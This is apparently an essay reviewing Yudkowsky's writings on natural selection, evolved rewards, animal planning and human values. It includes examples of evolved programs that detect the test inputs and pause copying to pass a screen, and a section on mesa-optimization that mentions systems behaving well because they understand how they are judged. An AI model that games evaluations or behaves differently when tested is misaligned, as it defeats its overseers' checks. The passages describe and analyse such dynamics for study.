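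Computer scientists have met the same problem when they breed programs. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one example from the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve ways of walking or crawling. Some instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed during the test.

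Charles Ofria had a harder time with programs that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to study a population in which no mutation made copying faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, he tested it separately and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The population's rate of copying rose anyway. The test used different inputs from the programs' normal environment, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs.

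Ofria made the inputs alike, but the rate rose again. Programs had evolved to use random numbers to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their copying. Some happened not to perform them during the test, passed, and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking each line's copying rate in the normal environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors there.

None of these programs understood that it was being tested. Variants that scored badly on Ofria's measure disappeared, and the survivors included some that scored well for a reason he hadn't thought of. The collection can't show how often this happens, because people remember and report the surprising cases.

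### When simple selection works

One commenter on the hen essay thought Yudkowsky had generalized from an unusual animal. Farmers keep hens together in extremely small cages, which they don't do with cows, apples or wheat. Breeders of most species ignore effects on neighbours, and yields still go up every year.

The essay's figures for milk support this. Output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965, and again by 2007. Better feed and care contributed, but so did breeding from the best producers. A cow's high yield comes mainly from her own body and takes little from other cows, so the best individual cows also make the best herd.

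Breeders selected Holstein cows for milk yield but did not measure fertility, which fell as yields rose. They later added fertility to the scores they use to choose bulls. They could correct the problem because a cow that fails to conceive is easy to notice.

Neighbours matter more in crops, because a tall wheat plant gets more light by shading the plants around it. A breeder who picks the best single plants may therefore favour height that doesn't benefit the field as a whole. An evolutionary biologist who commented on the essay explained that plant breeders deal with this by comparing groups of plants in small plots. He agreed that group selection often finds improvements that individual selection misses, but thought Yudkowsky had overstated how slowly evolution works when selection is strong.

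Another commenter told an unsourced story about a Swedish researcher who tried to raise wheat yields by planting only the biggest kernels. After five generations he had plants with six giant kernels per stalk. Yield depends on the number of kernels as well as their size, so he got bigger kernels without the higher yield he wanted.

Breeding for a target can fail whenever some variant raises the score without serving the breeder's purpose, and strong selection will find such a variant sooner if one exists. The risk is small when the score is close to the purpose and the side effects are visible, as when breeding cows for milk. Muir reduced the risk by scoring whole cages of hens, and Ofria by measuring his programs in the environment he cared about.

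One commenter said that artificial evolution gives people exactly what they ask for, even when they don't know what they are asking for. Another pointed out that this wasn't true of the hen breeders, who asked for eggs but got fewer by choosing individual hens than they would have by choosing groups.

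## Why did evolution build brains that learn and plan?

In "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism" (13 November 2007), Yudkowsky explains brains as a way to learn about things that change too quickly for genes to adapt through natural selection. Selection builds up information in DNA over thousands of generations, and even a simple mutation takes hundreds to spread. No single nut tree lasts that long, so a squirrel cannot inherit knowledge of where this year's nuts are. Its brain, which Yudkowsky calls a "protein computer", can learn where a tree is by looking.

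The essay describes three layers. Natural selection favours variants whose carriers actually left more descendants. Within one life, a brain repeats actions that led to a reward. A few brains can also predict an action's results before taking it.

### From a nut to a litter

Yudkowsky describes a male squirrel that eats a nut. The squirrel digests it, burns some of the calories that day and stores the rest as fat. The fat keeps him alive through the winter. He then mates, and months after the meal a female gives birth to young that carry half his genes.

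Natural selection can work through every link in this chain. If males with a stronger appetite for nuts leave more young, the genetic variants that produce that appetite become more common, no matter how many steps lie in between or whether those steps involve chemistry, weather or courtship. This process takes a long time and involves many deaths.

Reinforcement learning uses only the start of the chain. The squirrel's body detects calories or sickness soon after a meal, and his brain then strengthens or weakens the impulse to eat things that taste similar.

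A planner could in principle reason through the whole chain of consequences, working out in autumn that it will need fat in January and young in spring. Yudkowsky thinks only humans can imagine consequences that distant and varied.

The phrase "DNA consequentialism" is slightly misleading, because a consequentialist in these essays chooses actions by predicting their results, and selection doesn't predict anything. Still, squirrels like calories because ancestors that liked them left more young, so their tastes carry information about the past, even though nothing in the DNA understands it. One reader mocked the idea that DNA knows truths that baffle a squirrel, writing that a dropped brick obeys the laws of curved space without a brain, so perhaps bricks should be physics professors. But unlike a squirrel's tastes, the way a brick falls doesn't depend on what happened to earlier bricks.

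### Why the reward has to come quickly

An animal that learned directly from reproductive success would lose its taste for any food that stopped leading to offspring. Yudkowsky argues that animals don't learn this way because they would have to wait too long to find out whether a behavior led to offspring.

Delay also makes it hard to tell which action caused an outcome. If a squirrel makes 100 choices about food each day and its young arrive 200 days later, it will have made about 20,000 choices before the birth, most of which had little to do with it. A calorie signal gives separate feedback on each meal. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, describes the same difficulty for simulated animals. An animal rewarded only for surviving offspring would have to stumble on a series of unrewarded behaviours before it learned anything.

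Evolved rewards are therefore stand-ins for reproduction. Yudkowsky describes the link between calories and pleasure as an implicit belief, carried by the DNA, that calories lead to reproduction. The squirrel doesn't hold this belief, so he can't revise it if food becomes plentiful. Inherited rewards like this are one reason people's goals differ from fitness.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way of judging how its actions affect its fitness. Pain, for example, does this for many kinds of injury. They call this innate way of judging a motivation system and argue that it must evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates.

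The computer programs that Gwern Branwen compares in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* give a rough idea of how much experience each layer needs. In one evolutionary method, thousands of slightly different neural networks play an Atari game, and their scores determine the next average network, without any attempt to work out which moves helped. Reinforcement learning methods that adjust a network according to the moves it made need between a third and a tenth as much play.

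PILCO, a planning program that builds a model of its surroundings, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, while standard reinforcement learning can struggle to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to handle problems much harder than this one. This fits Yudkowsky's view that planning reduces the experience needed to learn but is hard to build, although what is hard for engineers may not be hard for evolution.

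### Learning can help selection

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* shows that learning can make it easier for variants that are useful only together to evolve. If an animal has 20 brain connections, each either on or off, and only one complete pattern is useful, a random set of genes has about a one-in-a-million chance of specifying that pattern (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

Suppose some animals inherit the correct settings for ten connections and can vary the other ten during their lives. They have only 1,024 combinations to try, so some will find the right one and leave more young. A genetic variant that correctly sets an eleventh connection halves the search, and selection can favour it at once. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

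The paper describes its own example as extreme and unrealistic, and later models give conflicting results on whether learning speeds up evolution. Learning can also slow evolution by letting animals with worse genes do nearly as well as those with better ones. When a reader raised the Baldwin effect in 2008, Yudkowsky called it "cute" but probably much less important than sex or science.

### Models in which rewards evolve

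Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, tested whether animals could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each of their simulated creatures inherited two neural networks. One controlled its actions and changed as it learned. The other rated how good its situation was, stayed fixed for life, and so served as inherited goals. Populations that both learned and evolved did better than populations that did only one. Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests of this comparison, so it is suggestive at best.

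Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the question a precise form. For a given learning agent, they defined the optimal reward function as

*r*\* = the reward function *r* that maximizes E[*F*(*h*)]

where *h* is the agent's history as it learns from *r*, *F* is the fitness that this history earns, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face.

Their first agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The corners varied between environments, so each agent had to learn where the food and water were during its life of 75,000 steps.

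The team tried 3,240 reward functions. Agents whose only reward was for not being hungry did very badly. These were the best values:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 in reward for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. But if agents were rewarded too much for not being thirsty, they kept drinking and ate too little.

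In the second experiment, two closed boxes held food that escaped unless the agent ate it as soon as the lid began to open. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent received a reward of -0.05 on most steps but -0.01 when a box was half open. Agents with this reward function learned to open the boxes while they were empty, so they could eat the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn to use the boxes. An observer might have called opening empty boxes curiosity or play.

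Singh and colleagues found these rewards by exhaustive search, so their results show what a good reward looks like but not that mutation and selection would find it. The advantage also depends on the agents' limitations. An agent that could work out that it had to drink to eat would not need a built-in dislike of thirst. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis made it a general principle that a designer can sometimes get better results by giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for the rewards that evolved in animals.

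*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates agents that hunt for food and reproduce or die depending on their age and energy, with no fitness score. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function, with mutations. Rewards for food evolved from random starting values, as one would expect. Rewards for movement sometimes became slightly negative, which saves energy. But sometimes they became strongly positive, which can make the agents overactive and worse at foraging, so selection does not always produce the most efficient reward.

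Bailey tried to solve the problem of rewards that go out of date. In his simulation, mothers adjusted the reward values they passed on, based on their own experience. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run, and it responded appropriately to new objects. Genes don't normally record a mother's experience, so the model is more like parents teaching their young than like the evolution of calorie signals.

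### Do only primates plan several steps ahead?

Yudkowsky's evidence for planning in animals was an experiment that Jürgen Döhl published in 1970. In a series of five transparent boxes, each box held the key to the next, and the last held food. A second series of five led to no food. A chimpanzee chose between two keys, each of which opened the first box of one series. To choose correctly, it had to trace the keys back from the food. Döhl's work of this kind relied heavily on one trained female, Julia, so it doesn't show how many other chimpanzees could do the same.

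Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that, as far as he knew, no non-primate species could do this. One reader named dolphins, crows and octopuses as exceptions, but cited no experiments.

Later work with crows makes the claim harder to defend. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber and colleagues (2019) gave crows tasks in which they had to use one tool to get another, then use the second to reach food. Screens kept the birds from seeing every stage at once, so they had to remember what was where. These tasks had fewer steps than the one Döhl gave Julia, but she could see all her boxes.

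The evidence from ravens is more disputed. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath reported that ravens chose a tool for opening a box that was no longer there, and kept it for later use. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Lind simulated the experiment with a program that learned only from rewards. The program also chose the tool, because earlier rewards had made the tool itself valuable. The ravens' choices therefore don't prove that they planned, though they may have.

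Some experiments had suggested that jays store food where they expect to go without it. Amodio and colleagues (2021) tested Eurasian jays twice for *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* and found that the birds spread their food about evenly between the available places. This result fitted neither planning nor the simpler explanation the team had tested.

Crows can probably plan a few steps ahead, so Yudkowsky was too firm in limiting this ability to primates. But none of these birds came close to linking a meal to offspring months later, and his explanation for evolved rewards requires only that animals can't make that link.

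### What brains cannot rewrite

In *Optimization and the Singularity*, from June 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished what an optimizer improves from the machinery that does the improving. Before humans, the machinery was mutation, recombination and selection, and the things it improved included cats and butterflies. Animal brains had little influence because a cat's learning dies with it, and a beaver that builds dams can't work out how to build a beehive. Humans can make almost anything, and language and writing let them add to what earlier people knew.

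Yudkowsky then argued that neither selection nor human thought had done much to improve its own machinery. Genes have changed how selection works only rarely, as when sexual reproduction evolved. People have invented science, but their brains have the same basic parts as those of the first farmers. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, couldn't rewrite his brain to follow it.

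A reader objected that learning does change the brain. Blind people who read Braille use their visual cortex for it, and part of the hippocampus grows in taxi drivers who memorize a city. These cases show that Yudkowsky was wrong to describe the brain as "running untouched in the background". But the taxi drivers don't decide how their hippocampus should change, so his point about deliberate redesign is still correct.

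Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, consider a bigger challenge to the division into layers. Patterns of brain activity might copy themselves with variations, and the more useful ones might spread. If so, a form of natural selection would operate within a single life and could even produce new reward functions during it. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

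Yudkowsky expected AI to differ from brains because it could rewrite the code that does its thinking, so each improvement might help it find the next. He compared an AI too weak to improve itself with a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He argued that selection of roughly constant strength had produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each step, in reply to people who expected each improvement to require exponentially more effort than the last.

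One reader replied with an example from computing. Better algorithms cut the work of sorting *n* items from about *n*² steps to about *n* log *n*. For a million items, that reduces a trillion steps to about 20 million, a 50,000-fold gain. But any method has to look at each item at least once, so further improvements can gain at most another factor of 20. Yudkowsky conceded that his own argument was only an analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions. It gives a reason why self-improving AI might break with past trends, but it can't be used to estimate how fast the AI would improve.

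### An optimizer inside an optimizer

Both essays describe one optimizer building another. Selection favours reproduction, but the brains it produced look for food, safety and mates. AI researchers later worried that training a machine learning system for one result might similarly produce a system that itself plans towards a different one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this mesa-optimization in 2019.

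Gwern Branwen gives a simple example of slow training that produces a faster learner. A neural network with a memory is trained to run a T-shaped maze in which the reward changes sides from time to time. Training takes many runs, but the finished network adapts to a change within a few tries. It keeps track of failures in its memory, so after several failures on the left, it starts going right.

He describes a general pattern in which a slow outer process shapes a fast inner one. The outer process responds to the outcomes that finally matter, such as death, bankruptcy or a lost match, while the inner process learns from quicker signals that can mislead it. DeepMind used both to train 30 agents to play a capture-the-flag video game. Each agent learned from points it earned during play, while the outer process replaced agents that performed poorly with mutated versions of better ones, so an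 agent that collected points but lost matches tended to disappear. The mutations could change how much an agent valued each kind of point.

Branwen thinks pain plays the outer role within a person, overriding plans that damage the body. He cites attempts to build gloves and socks that warned people who had lost their sense of pain. The wearers ignored the warnings. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, people switched them off, did the harmful thing and switched them on again. The story shows why letting a planner control its own warning signals could be dangerous, but his account of why pain evolved is still a conjecture.

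Yudkowsky's two essays anticipate the basic structure of mesa-optimization, including the possibility that the inner optimizer's goals stop serving the outer criterion when conditions change. They don't apply it to AI training. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, people deliberately design an AI that can redesign itself, and the essay doesn't discuss the possibility that training might produce a planner nobody intended. Neither essay explains when training would favour planning over fixed habits, or discusses a system that behaves well because it understands how its trainers judge it.

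"Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism" also treats the signal that trains an animal as if it were the animal's goal. Yudkowsky writes that DNA builds a brain that "seeks calories". But a squirrel rewarded with calories might learn to seek oak trees instead, and keep visiting them after the nuts are gone.

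## Why do people not want what evolution selected for?

Unlike a squirrel, a person can work out that a nut eaten in autumn leads to young in spring, and so could ignore evolved rewards and aim directly at spreading their genes. Almost nobody does this. People eat sweets that harm them, and they invented condoms. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection produced minds that want so many other things.

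### A creature that wanted only fitness

Yudkowsky first argues that a mind could have inclusive genetic fitness as its only goal. It would eat because it knew that starving animals have no young, and it would refuse dessert once sugar began to damage its health. It would have sex only to reproduce. After menopause, a woman with such a mind would look after her grandchildren until she was so ill that she consumed more than she contributed, and then she would kill herself.

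Yudkowsky argues that a creature without hunger would still have a reason to eat if it knew it would otherwise starve, because eating would serve its goal. This is his reply to the objection that an animal without hunger would starve. He makes a similar argument about curiosity. If investigating without a specific use in mind tends to be useful, a creature can learn this and act on it, so it need not miss discoveries whose use nobody could foresee.

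He adds that such a creature would not invent condoms. This is not quite right, because a couple who cared only about fitness might use them to space their births, though not to enjoy sex while remaining childless. Parents who have fewer young at a time can sometimes raise more of them, like the bird that lays four eggs instead of eight.

The creature would also need a great deal of knowledge. Biologists only worked out in the last century how organisms can reproduce more through reciprocal altruism (helping those who are likely to return the help) or costly signalling (displays that are hard to fake because they take a lot of resources to produce). Yudkowsky writes that without such knowledge, an agent that set out to maximize its fitness "would fall flat on its face".

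An organism that pursued fitness directly would also have to think fast. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away at once, and she would burn it badly if she first had to estimate how the injury would affect her chances of reproducing. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, agents also did better with a built-in dislike of thirst than with fitness as their only reward. So even a designer who cared only about fitness might have kept some of the drives.

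### Why selection did not produce it

One reason is that no brain had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness. Nobody thought of natural selection until the nineteenth century, and inclusive genetic fitness is a subtler idea. Yudkowsky considers whether people could have been born with the concept and a library of strategies for increasing their fitness. A person born believing that eating fatty food usually leads to fitness could then drop the belief when it stopped being true. He thinks this is possible in principle, but natural selection would have had to build it from small mutations.

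Another reason is that animals evolved to learn from rewards long before any human ancestor could plan for distant results. These rewards came from eating, building nests, scaring off competitors and helping siblings.

Planning evolved as a way to get more of these existing rewards. Yudkowsky calls this "a relatively simple hack" compared with building a fitness maximizer from scratch. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. The writer inherited hunger from his ancestors, but he had to work out for himself that opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese would satisfy it.

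A human engineer who had just invented planning could have replaced the old rewards with a statement such as "fatty foods and sex usually improve your fitness". Programmers call this refactoring. Natural selection can't do it, for much the same reason it can't turn the retina around. Suppose a mutation weakened hunger in an early human who could plan but knew nothing about fitness. He would eat less and probably leave fewer children. Weakening the drive would be an advantage only after something else served the same function, and a replacement would bring little advantage while the drive still worked.

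Yudkowsky offers no fossil or genetic evidence for this history, so it remains a plausible conjecture about how human planning evolved. He thinks a billion more years of selection might produce a fitness maximizer, and mentions *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle about intelligent creatures that have gradually evolved to be obsessed with outbreeding one another.

### The source of the word "godshatter"

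Yudkowsky writes that one pure utility function "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". Each shard is something that people want for its own sake because wanting it, or something like it, once tended to increase reproduction. People still want these things when doing so no longer increases reproduction, as when they have sex with birth control or listen to Bach on a CD.

Yudkowsky took the word "godshatter" from *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge. In the novel, a superhuman intelligence called Old One rebuilds a dead man, Pham Nuwen, as its agent. When an enemy destroys Old One, Old One uses its last effort to transfer information into Pham. The transfer nearly kills him, but he later uses the information to defeat the enemy. A comment on LessWrong's *Vernor Vinge who coined the term technological singularity* explains godshatter as the most a god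 can pack into a pile of atoms. Other writers had borrowed the word before him. Kazlev (2001), in *Godshatter*, an entry in an encyclopedia of an imagined future, used it for the mental fragmentation of a lesser being that a greater intelligence has partly taken over.

Yudkowsky changed the relation between the god and the human. Old One is far more intelligent than Pham and knows more than a human brain can hold, whereas natural selection has no intelligence and its criterion can be stated in one sentence. Human ancestors did not inherit that criterion because their brains could not represent it or act on it.

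### Running an adaptation

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky uses the taste for sugar as an example. Someone who eats ice cream is acting on an inherited taste, not miscalculating how to have more descendants. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes Tooby and Cosmides's explanation that natural selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and adjust her behaviour to suit it. Selection affects what the ice cream eater does only through the genes she inherited.

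Yudkowsky compares the taste with a screwdriver made for cross-head screws. The screwdriver won't change shape when its owner needs to turn a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind. It might slip and cut the owner's hand, which nobody intended. A murderer might buy it as a weapon, and a child might find it and use it as a chisel.

The cause of a person's taste for sugar lies in their ancestors, who ate sweet food and reproduced. People inherit a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make them want more of whatever they have just eaten. In a rich country, this may lead a woman to eat chocolate, gain weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children, even though the taste became common because it helped her ancestors have more. She can decide for herself what the chocolate means to her. Yudkowsky likes chocolate and would be happy for someone to redesign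 either it or his biochemistry.

One reader compared the essay's title to saying that the chess computer Deep Blue executes instructions and therefore does not seek good positions. Deep Blue does both, so executing instructions doesn't rule out seeking a goal. But a goal-seeker changes its behaviour when different behaviour would serve the goal better. Deep Blue does this when it evaluates positions during the game and changes its plan after an unexpected move. People are similarly flexible in getting sweets but not in pursuing fitness, since sugar did not start to taste worse when it became plentiful.

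### Causes in ancestors and motives in brains

*Evolutionary Psychology* distinguishes cognitive causes, which Yudkowsky writes are "made of neurons", from evolutionary causes, which are "made of ancestors". Biologists say that anger exists because angry ancestors had more children. The essay is largely a reply to people who mistakenly conclude from this that a man who gets angry after a punch in the nose is subconsciously trying to become a father.

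Subconscious motives, like conscious ones, are made of neurons. Yudkowsky gives the example of Stalin, who may have sincerely believed that he was an altruist. If power corrupted him, something in his brain must have responded to gaining and losing power, whether or not he noticed it. Similarly, a subconscious wish for children would need some circuit that responded to the prospect of having them. If the circuits for anger include nothing that does this, the angry man has no such wish, even subconsciously.

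In another example, a man and a woman meet in a bar. He likes her clear skin, which was once a sign of fertility but now comes from makeup. She likes his confident smile, which was once a sign that a man could provide for children. They use birth control and never see each other again. Neither has failed at what they were trying to do, because neither was trying to reproduce.

In a February 2009 post, Yudkowsky showed that explaining a behavior as an evolved response leads to different predictions than explaining it as a strategy. Suppose someone claims that managers are rude to subordinates "to signal their higher status". If the rudeness is an evolved response, managers might unknowingly be ruder when attractive women are watching, or be just as rude when they post anonymously online. If it is a strategy for gaining status, conscious or not, its style should vary between cultures, and managers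 should use it most in front of the people they want to impress. A reader compared the evolved response to a machine that always prints "5" because its maker expected the question "what is 2 + 3?". A strategy is more like a calculator, which can also answer questions its maker did not expect.

Robin Hanson agreed that the distinction made sense but thought it less useful than Yudkowsky did, since most actions probably combine evolved tendencies with conscious and unconscious calculation. Another commenter gave the example of fear of heights. People acquire it easily because of their evolutionary history, but it also depends on whether they have had a bad fall and partly on how dangerous they think a particular cliff is. Yudkowsky answered that people may be messy, but what happens in a brain is still distinct from what happened to its ancestors. He was right about that, but the example still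 shows how hard it can be to tell which parts of a person's behaviour would change in new circumstances.

### Do parents love their children for the sake of their genes?

Parental love evolved because children carry their parents' genes. Yudkowsky argues in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* that parents still "care about children for their own sake", and that the genes explain only why such parents exist. He rejects the cynical view that love is a cover for a desire to spread one's genes.

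The experiment in the title comes from Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989), in *Human Grief*. They asked Canadian adults to judge how much parents would grieve the deaths of children of different ages. They compared the answers with reproductive value, roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have.

The curve for reproductive value depends on how many children die young. If half of all girls die before 15 and the survivors have four children each, a newborn girl can expect two children and a 15-year-old can expect four. If nearly all girls survive and have two children each, a newborn and a 15-year-old can both expect about two.

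Yudkowsky reports that imagined grief over a child's death rose with the child's age until just before adolescence, then fell. This grief had a correlation of 0.64 with reproductive value by age among modern Canadians, but 0.92 with reproductive value by age among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people in southern Africa. He reasoned that if grief were secretly about reproduction, it would follow the Canadian pattern, because the parents lived in Canada.

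This is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thought. The participants were imagining other people's grief. He was reassured by the sample of 221 people, but as one commenter pointed out, the correlation compares average ratings at ten ages, and two smooth curves that rise and fall will often correlate strongly. A more direct test would be whether parents grieve for a child they know is sterile. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be very disturbed to learn that they did not.

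Yudkowsky's argument against the cynic does not depend on the study. To show that parents are secretly selfish, the cynic needs evidence about what parents want, and the history of their genes doesn't provide it. He jokes that one might as well accuse a supermarket worker of seeing the groceries correctly only to maximize his inclusive genetic fitness.

But the argument doesn't show that people have no hidden motives. *Response to Buller* includes the objection that evolutionary psychologists often propose unconscious motives aimed at particular parts of fitness, such as competing with rivals, even though they deny that people have a single unconscious motive aimed at fitness itself. A father who pushes his daughter towards a prestigious university may partly want to impress his neighbours. Whether he does depends on his mind, and we can't infer it from the fact that love and ambition both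 evolved.

### "So what?"

Yudkowsky is glad that people did not inherit selection's single criterion. *Thou Art Godshatter* asks what they would do with a billion galaxies if they had, other than fill them with efficient replicators. He admits that he is "a human who says so" and that his tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge came from the same process he finds unsatisfying, but he responds, "So what?"

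In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (July 2008), Yudkowsky argues that parental love, romance, honour and even true altruism were shaped by natural selection among hunter-gatherers. He thinks this explains why people have these values but gives them no reason to value them less.

This is a good answer to someone who says that love is worthless because it evolved. But selection also produced jealousy and cruelty, so an evolutionary origin can't count in a desire's favour either. People have to judge their desires by their other desires and beliefs. Yudkowsky does this openly when he rejects a future of replicators because he finds it dull.

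### Some people want many descendants

Wanting many children is not the same as wanting inclusive genetic fitness. Some Christian families, known as Quiverfull, try to have as many children as they can, and a few men donate sperm on a large scale, but these people do not necessarily want what selection favours. Someone who wanted only fitness would let one of her children die to save three of her sister's, if all had the same prospects, because each child has a one-half chance of sharing a rare variant with her and each niece or nephew has a one-quarter chance. Most Quiverfull parents would presumably be horrified by this trade, and they also have religious reasons for their large families.

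The desire for children could, however, become more common. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex was usually enough to produce children. Now the number of children a couple has depends much more on whether they want a family. Suppose that 1% of people want large families and raise four children each, while everyone else raises two. If all the children in large families inherit their parents' desire, 91% of people will have it after ten generations, but if only half inherit it, it will not spread. Yudkowsky allowed for such a change when he wrote that people have not become true fitness maximizers, "at least not yet".

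### Does parental love come close enough?

A stronger objection is that evolved motives often track fitness well. Parents feed and protect their children, who carry their genes, so perhaps selection succeeded even if parents don't think about genes. This view fits Segal and Bouchard's finding, in *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives* (1993), that people who had lost an identical twin rated their grief higher than people who had lost a fraternal twin. Fraternal twins are genetically no closer than ordinary siblings. But identical twins may also be closer friends, so the ratings don't show that grief responds to shared genes themselves.

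Yudkowsky can accept that love correlates with fitness, since he thinks selection produced it, but he claims that the correlation depends on circumstances. A couple with two children may know that they could afford to raise five, and that having five would leave them more descendants. If they are happy with two, that gives them no reason to have more, because loving the children they have does not require them to increase the number. Adoptive parents can also love a child with whom they share no recent ancestor.

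The objection does count against one of Yudkowsky's stronger statements, that people are "as alien to evolution as our Maker is alien to us". A parent's devotion to her children is much closer to what evolution selected for than a love of Bach is. People don't want fitness for its own sake, but how far their desires lead them away from it depends on the desire and on the choices their circumstances offer.

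## Is the evolutionary psychology behind this account sound?

Yudkowsky relied on the work of Cosmides and Tooby, who led the best-known school of evolutionary psychology from Santa Barbara, California. Most of the school's critics agree that the mind evolved, but they disagree with the school about how much of an adult's mind genes specify. The answer affects whether people inherited as many separate desires as the godshatter account supposes.

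### The Santa Barbara programme

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argued that the mind consists of many mechanisms for processing information, which natural selection shaped in ancestral environments. They thought many of these mechanisms were each specialized for one recurrent problem, such as choosing a mate, learning a language or cooperating. They were arguing against what they called the Standard Social Science Model, on which babies start life with a few general abilities to learn and their culture supplies nearly everything else.

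They argued for specialization on the grounds that no single standard of success fits every problem. For example, sharing food with a sibling is beneficial, but having children with one is harmful. An animal that had to learn this by general trial and error would make too many harmful mistakes.

This is a good argument that a learner needs some inherited guidance, but it doesn't settle how detailed that guidance has to be, since a taste for calories was enough for the squirrel.

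### Why complex machinery should be the same in everyone

Yudkowsky argued in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (24 June 2008) that people must all have nearly the same brain design because they reproduce sexually. If an adaptation needs six genes, and 10% of the population carries each of them independently, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. Carrying one of the genes therefore almost never helps, and selection does little to spread it. Even if 90% of people carried each gene, only about 53% would have all six.

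Tooby and Cosmides had made the same argument with car engines. An engine built from a random mixture of Honda and Toyota parts won't run, because the parts have to fit each other, though they can be any colour. Similarly, parents' genes for complex machinery have to match closely for their children to get working machinery, while genes with superficial effects can differ.

One reader objected that a gene B that depends on gene A can spread when only 20% of the population has A, provided B does no harm without it. This is true, since a 5% advantage alongside A would still average 1%. But the more genes an adaptation requires, the less often they occur together. If it requires six genes, each carried by 20% of the population, only about one person in 16,000 has them all.

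Complex adaptations can vary within a sexual species in more ways than Yudkowsky allowed. He called them "necessarily universal" except for differences between males and females, which persist because neither sex ever replaces the other. But male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, come in three types that differ in size, plumage and how they get mates. In 2016 two teams of geneticists traced the types to a stretch of about a hundred genes that had flipped on its chromosome. The flipped version seldom recombines with the ordinary one, so its genes are usually inherited together. Nobody has shown that anything similar divides human minds.

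A more important limit is that the argument covers only a mechanism's design, not its strength. Many genes with small effects can make a drive stronger or weaker, as they do with height. Two people might both have the machinery for curiosity and jealousy, but in such different strengths that they want very different lives. Another reader made the related point that human variation may be tiny compared with the variation among all possible minds and still be enormous to humans.

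A trait can also be universal without being an inherited adaptation. People in every known society cook, but they could have learned it from one another. Yudkowsky's example of a universal trait was that people in every culture show emotions with the same facial expressions. But Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to read the gasping face that Westerners call fearful as angry or threatening.

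### Catching cheats with four cards

Cosmides tried to show that people have an inherited mechanism for detecting cheats, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In one version, a bouncer enforces the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. Four cards represent four customers, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides read "drinking beer", "drinking coke", "25 years old" and "16 years old". The bouncer needs to turn over only the first and last cards, since only those two customers could be breaking the rule.

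Suppose a clerk has to check that every student file with a D rating is marked with code 3. Four cards, each with a file's rating on one side and its code on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The right cards to turn over are D and 7, but people usually choose D alone, or D and 3. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) report in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* that only 5–30% of people choose correctly when a rule merely describes something, compared with 65–80% when it sets the terms of an exchange and breaking it means cheating.

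Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tallied the results of earlier experiments. All 16 experiments with rules about exchanges had found a substantial improvement over abstract rules. Of the 19 with other everyday rules, such as rules about food or travel, three had found a substantial improvement and two a weak one.

She explained this by the evolution of cooperation. Helping others in return for help can't evolve unless helpers can spot cheats, who take help without returning it. To separate a search for cheats from ordinary logic, she reversed the rule to "If you pay the cost, then you take the benefit." The logical way to test this rule is to check the people who paid and the people who didn't take the benefit. Someone looking for cheats would check those who took the benefit and those who didn't pay. Her participants tended to look for cheats, and so got the logic wrong.

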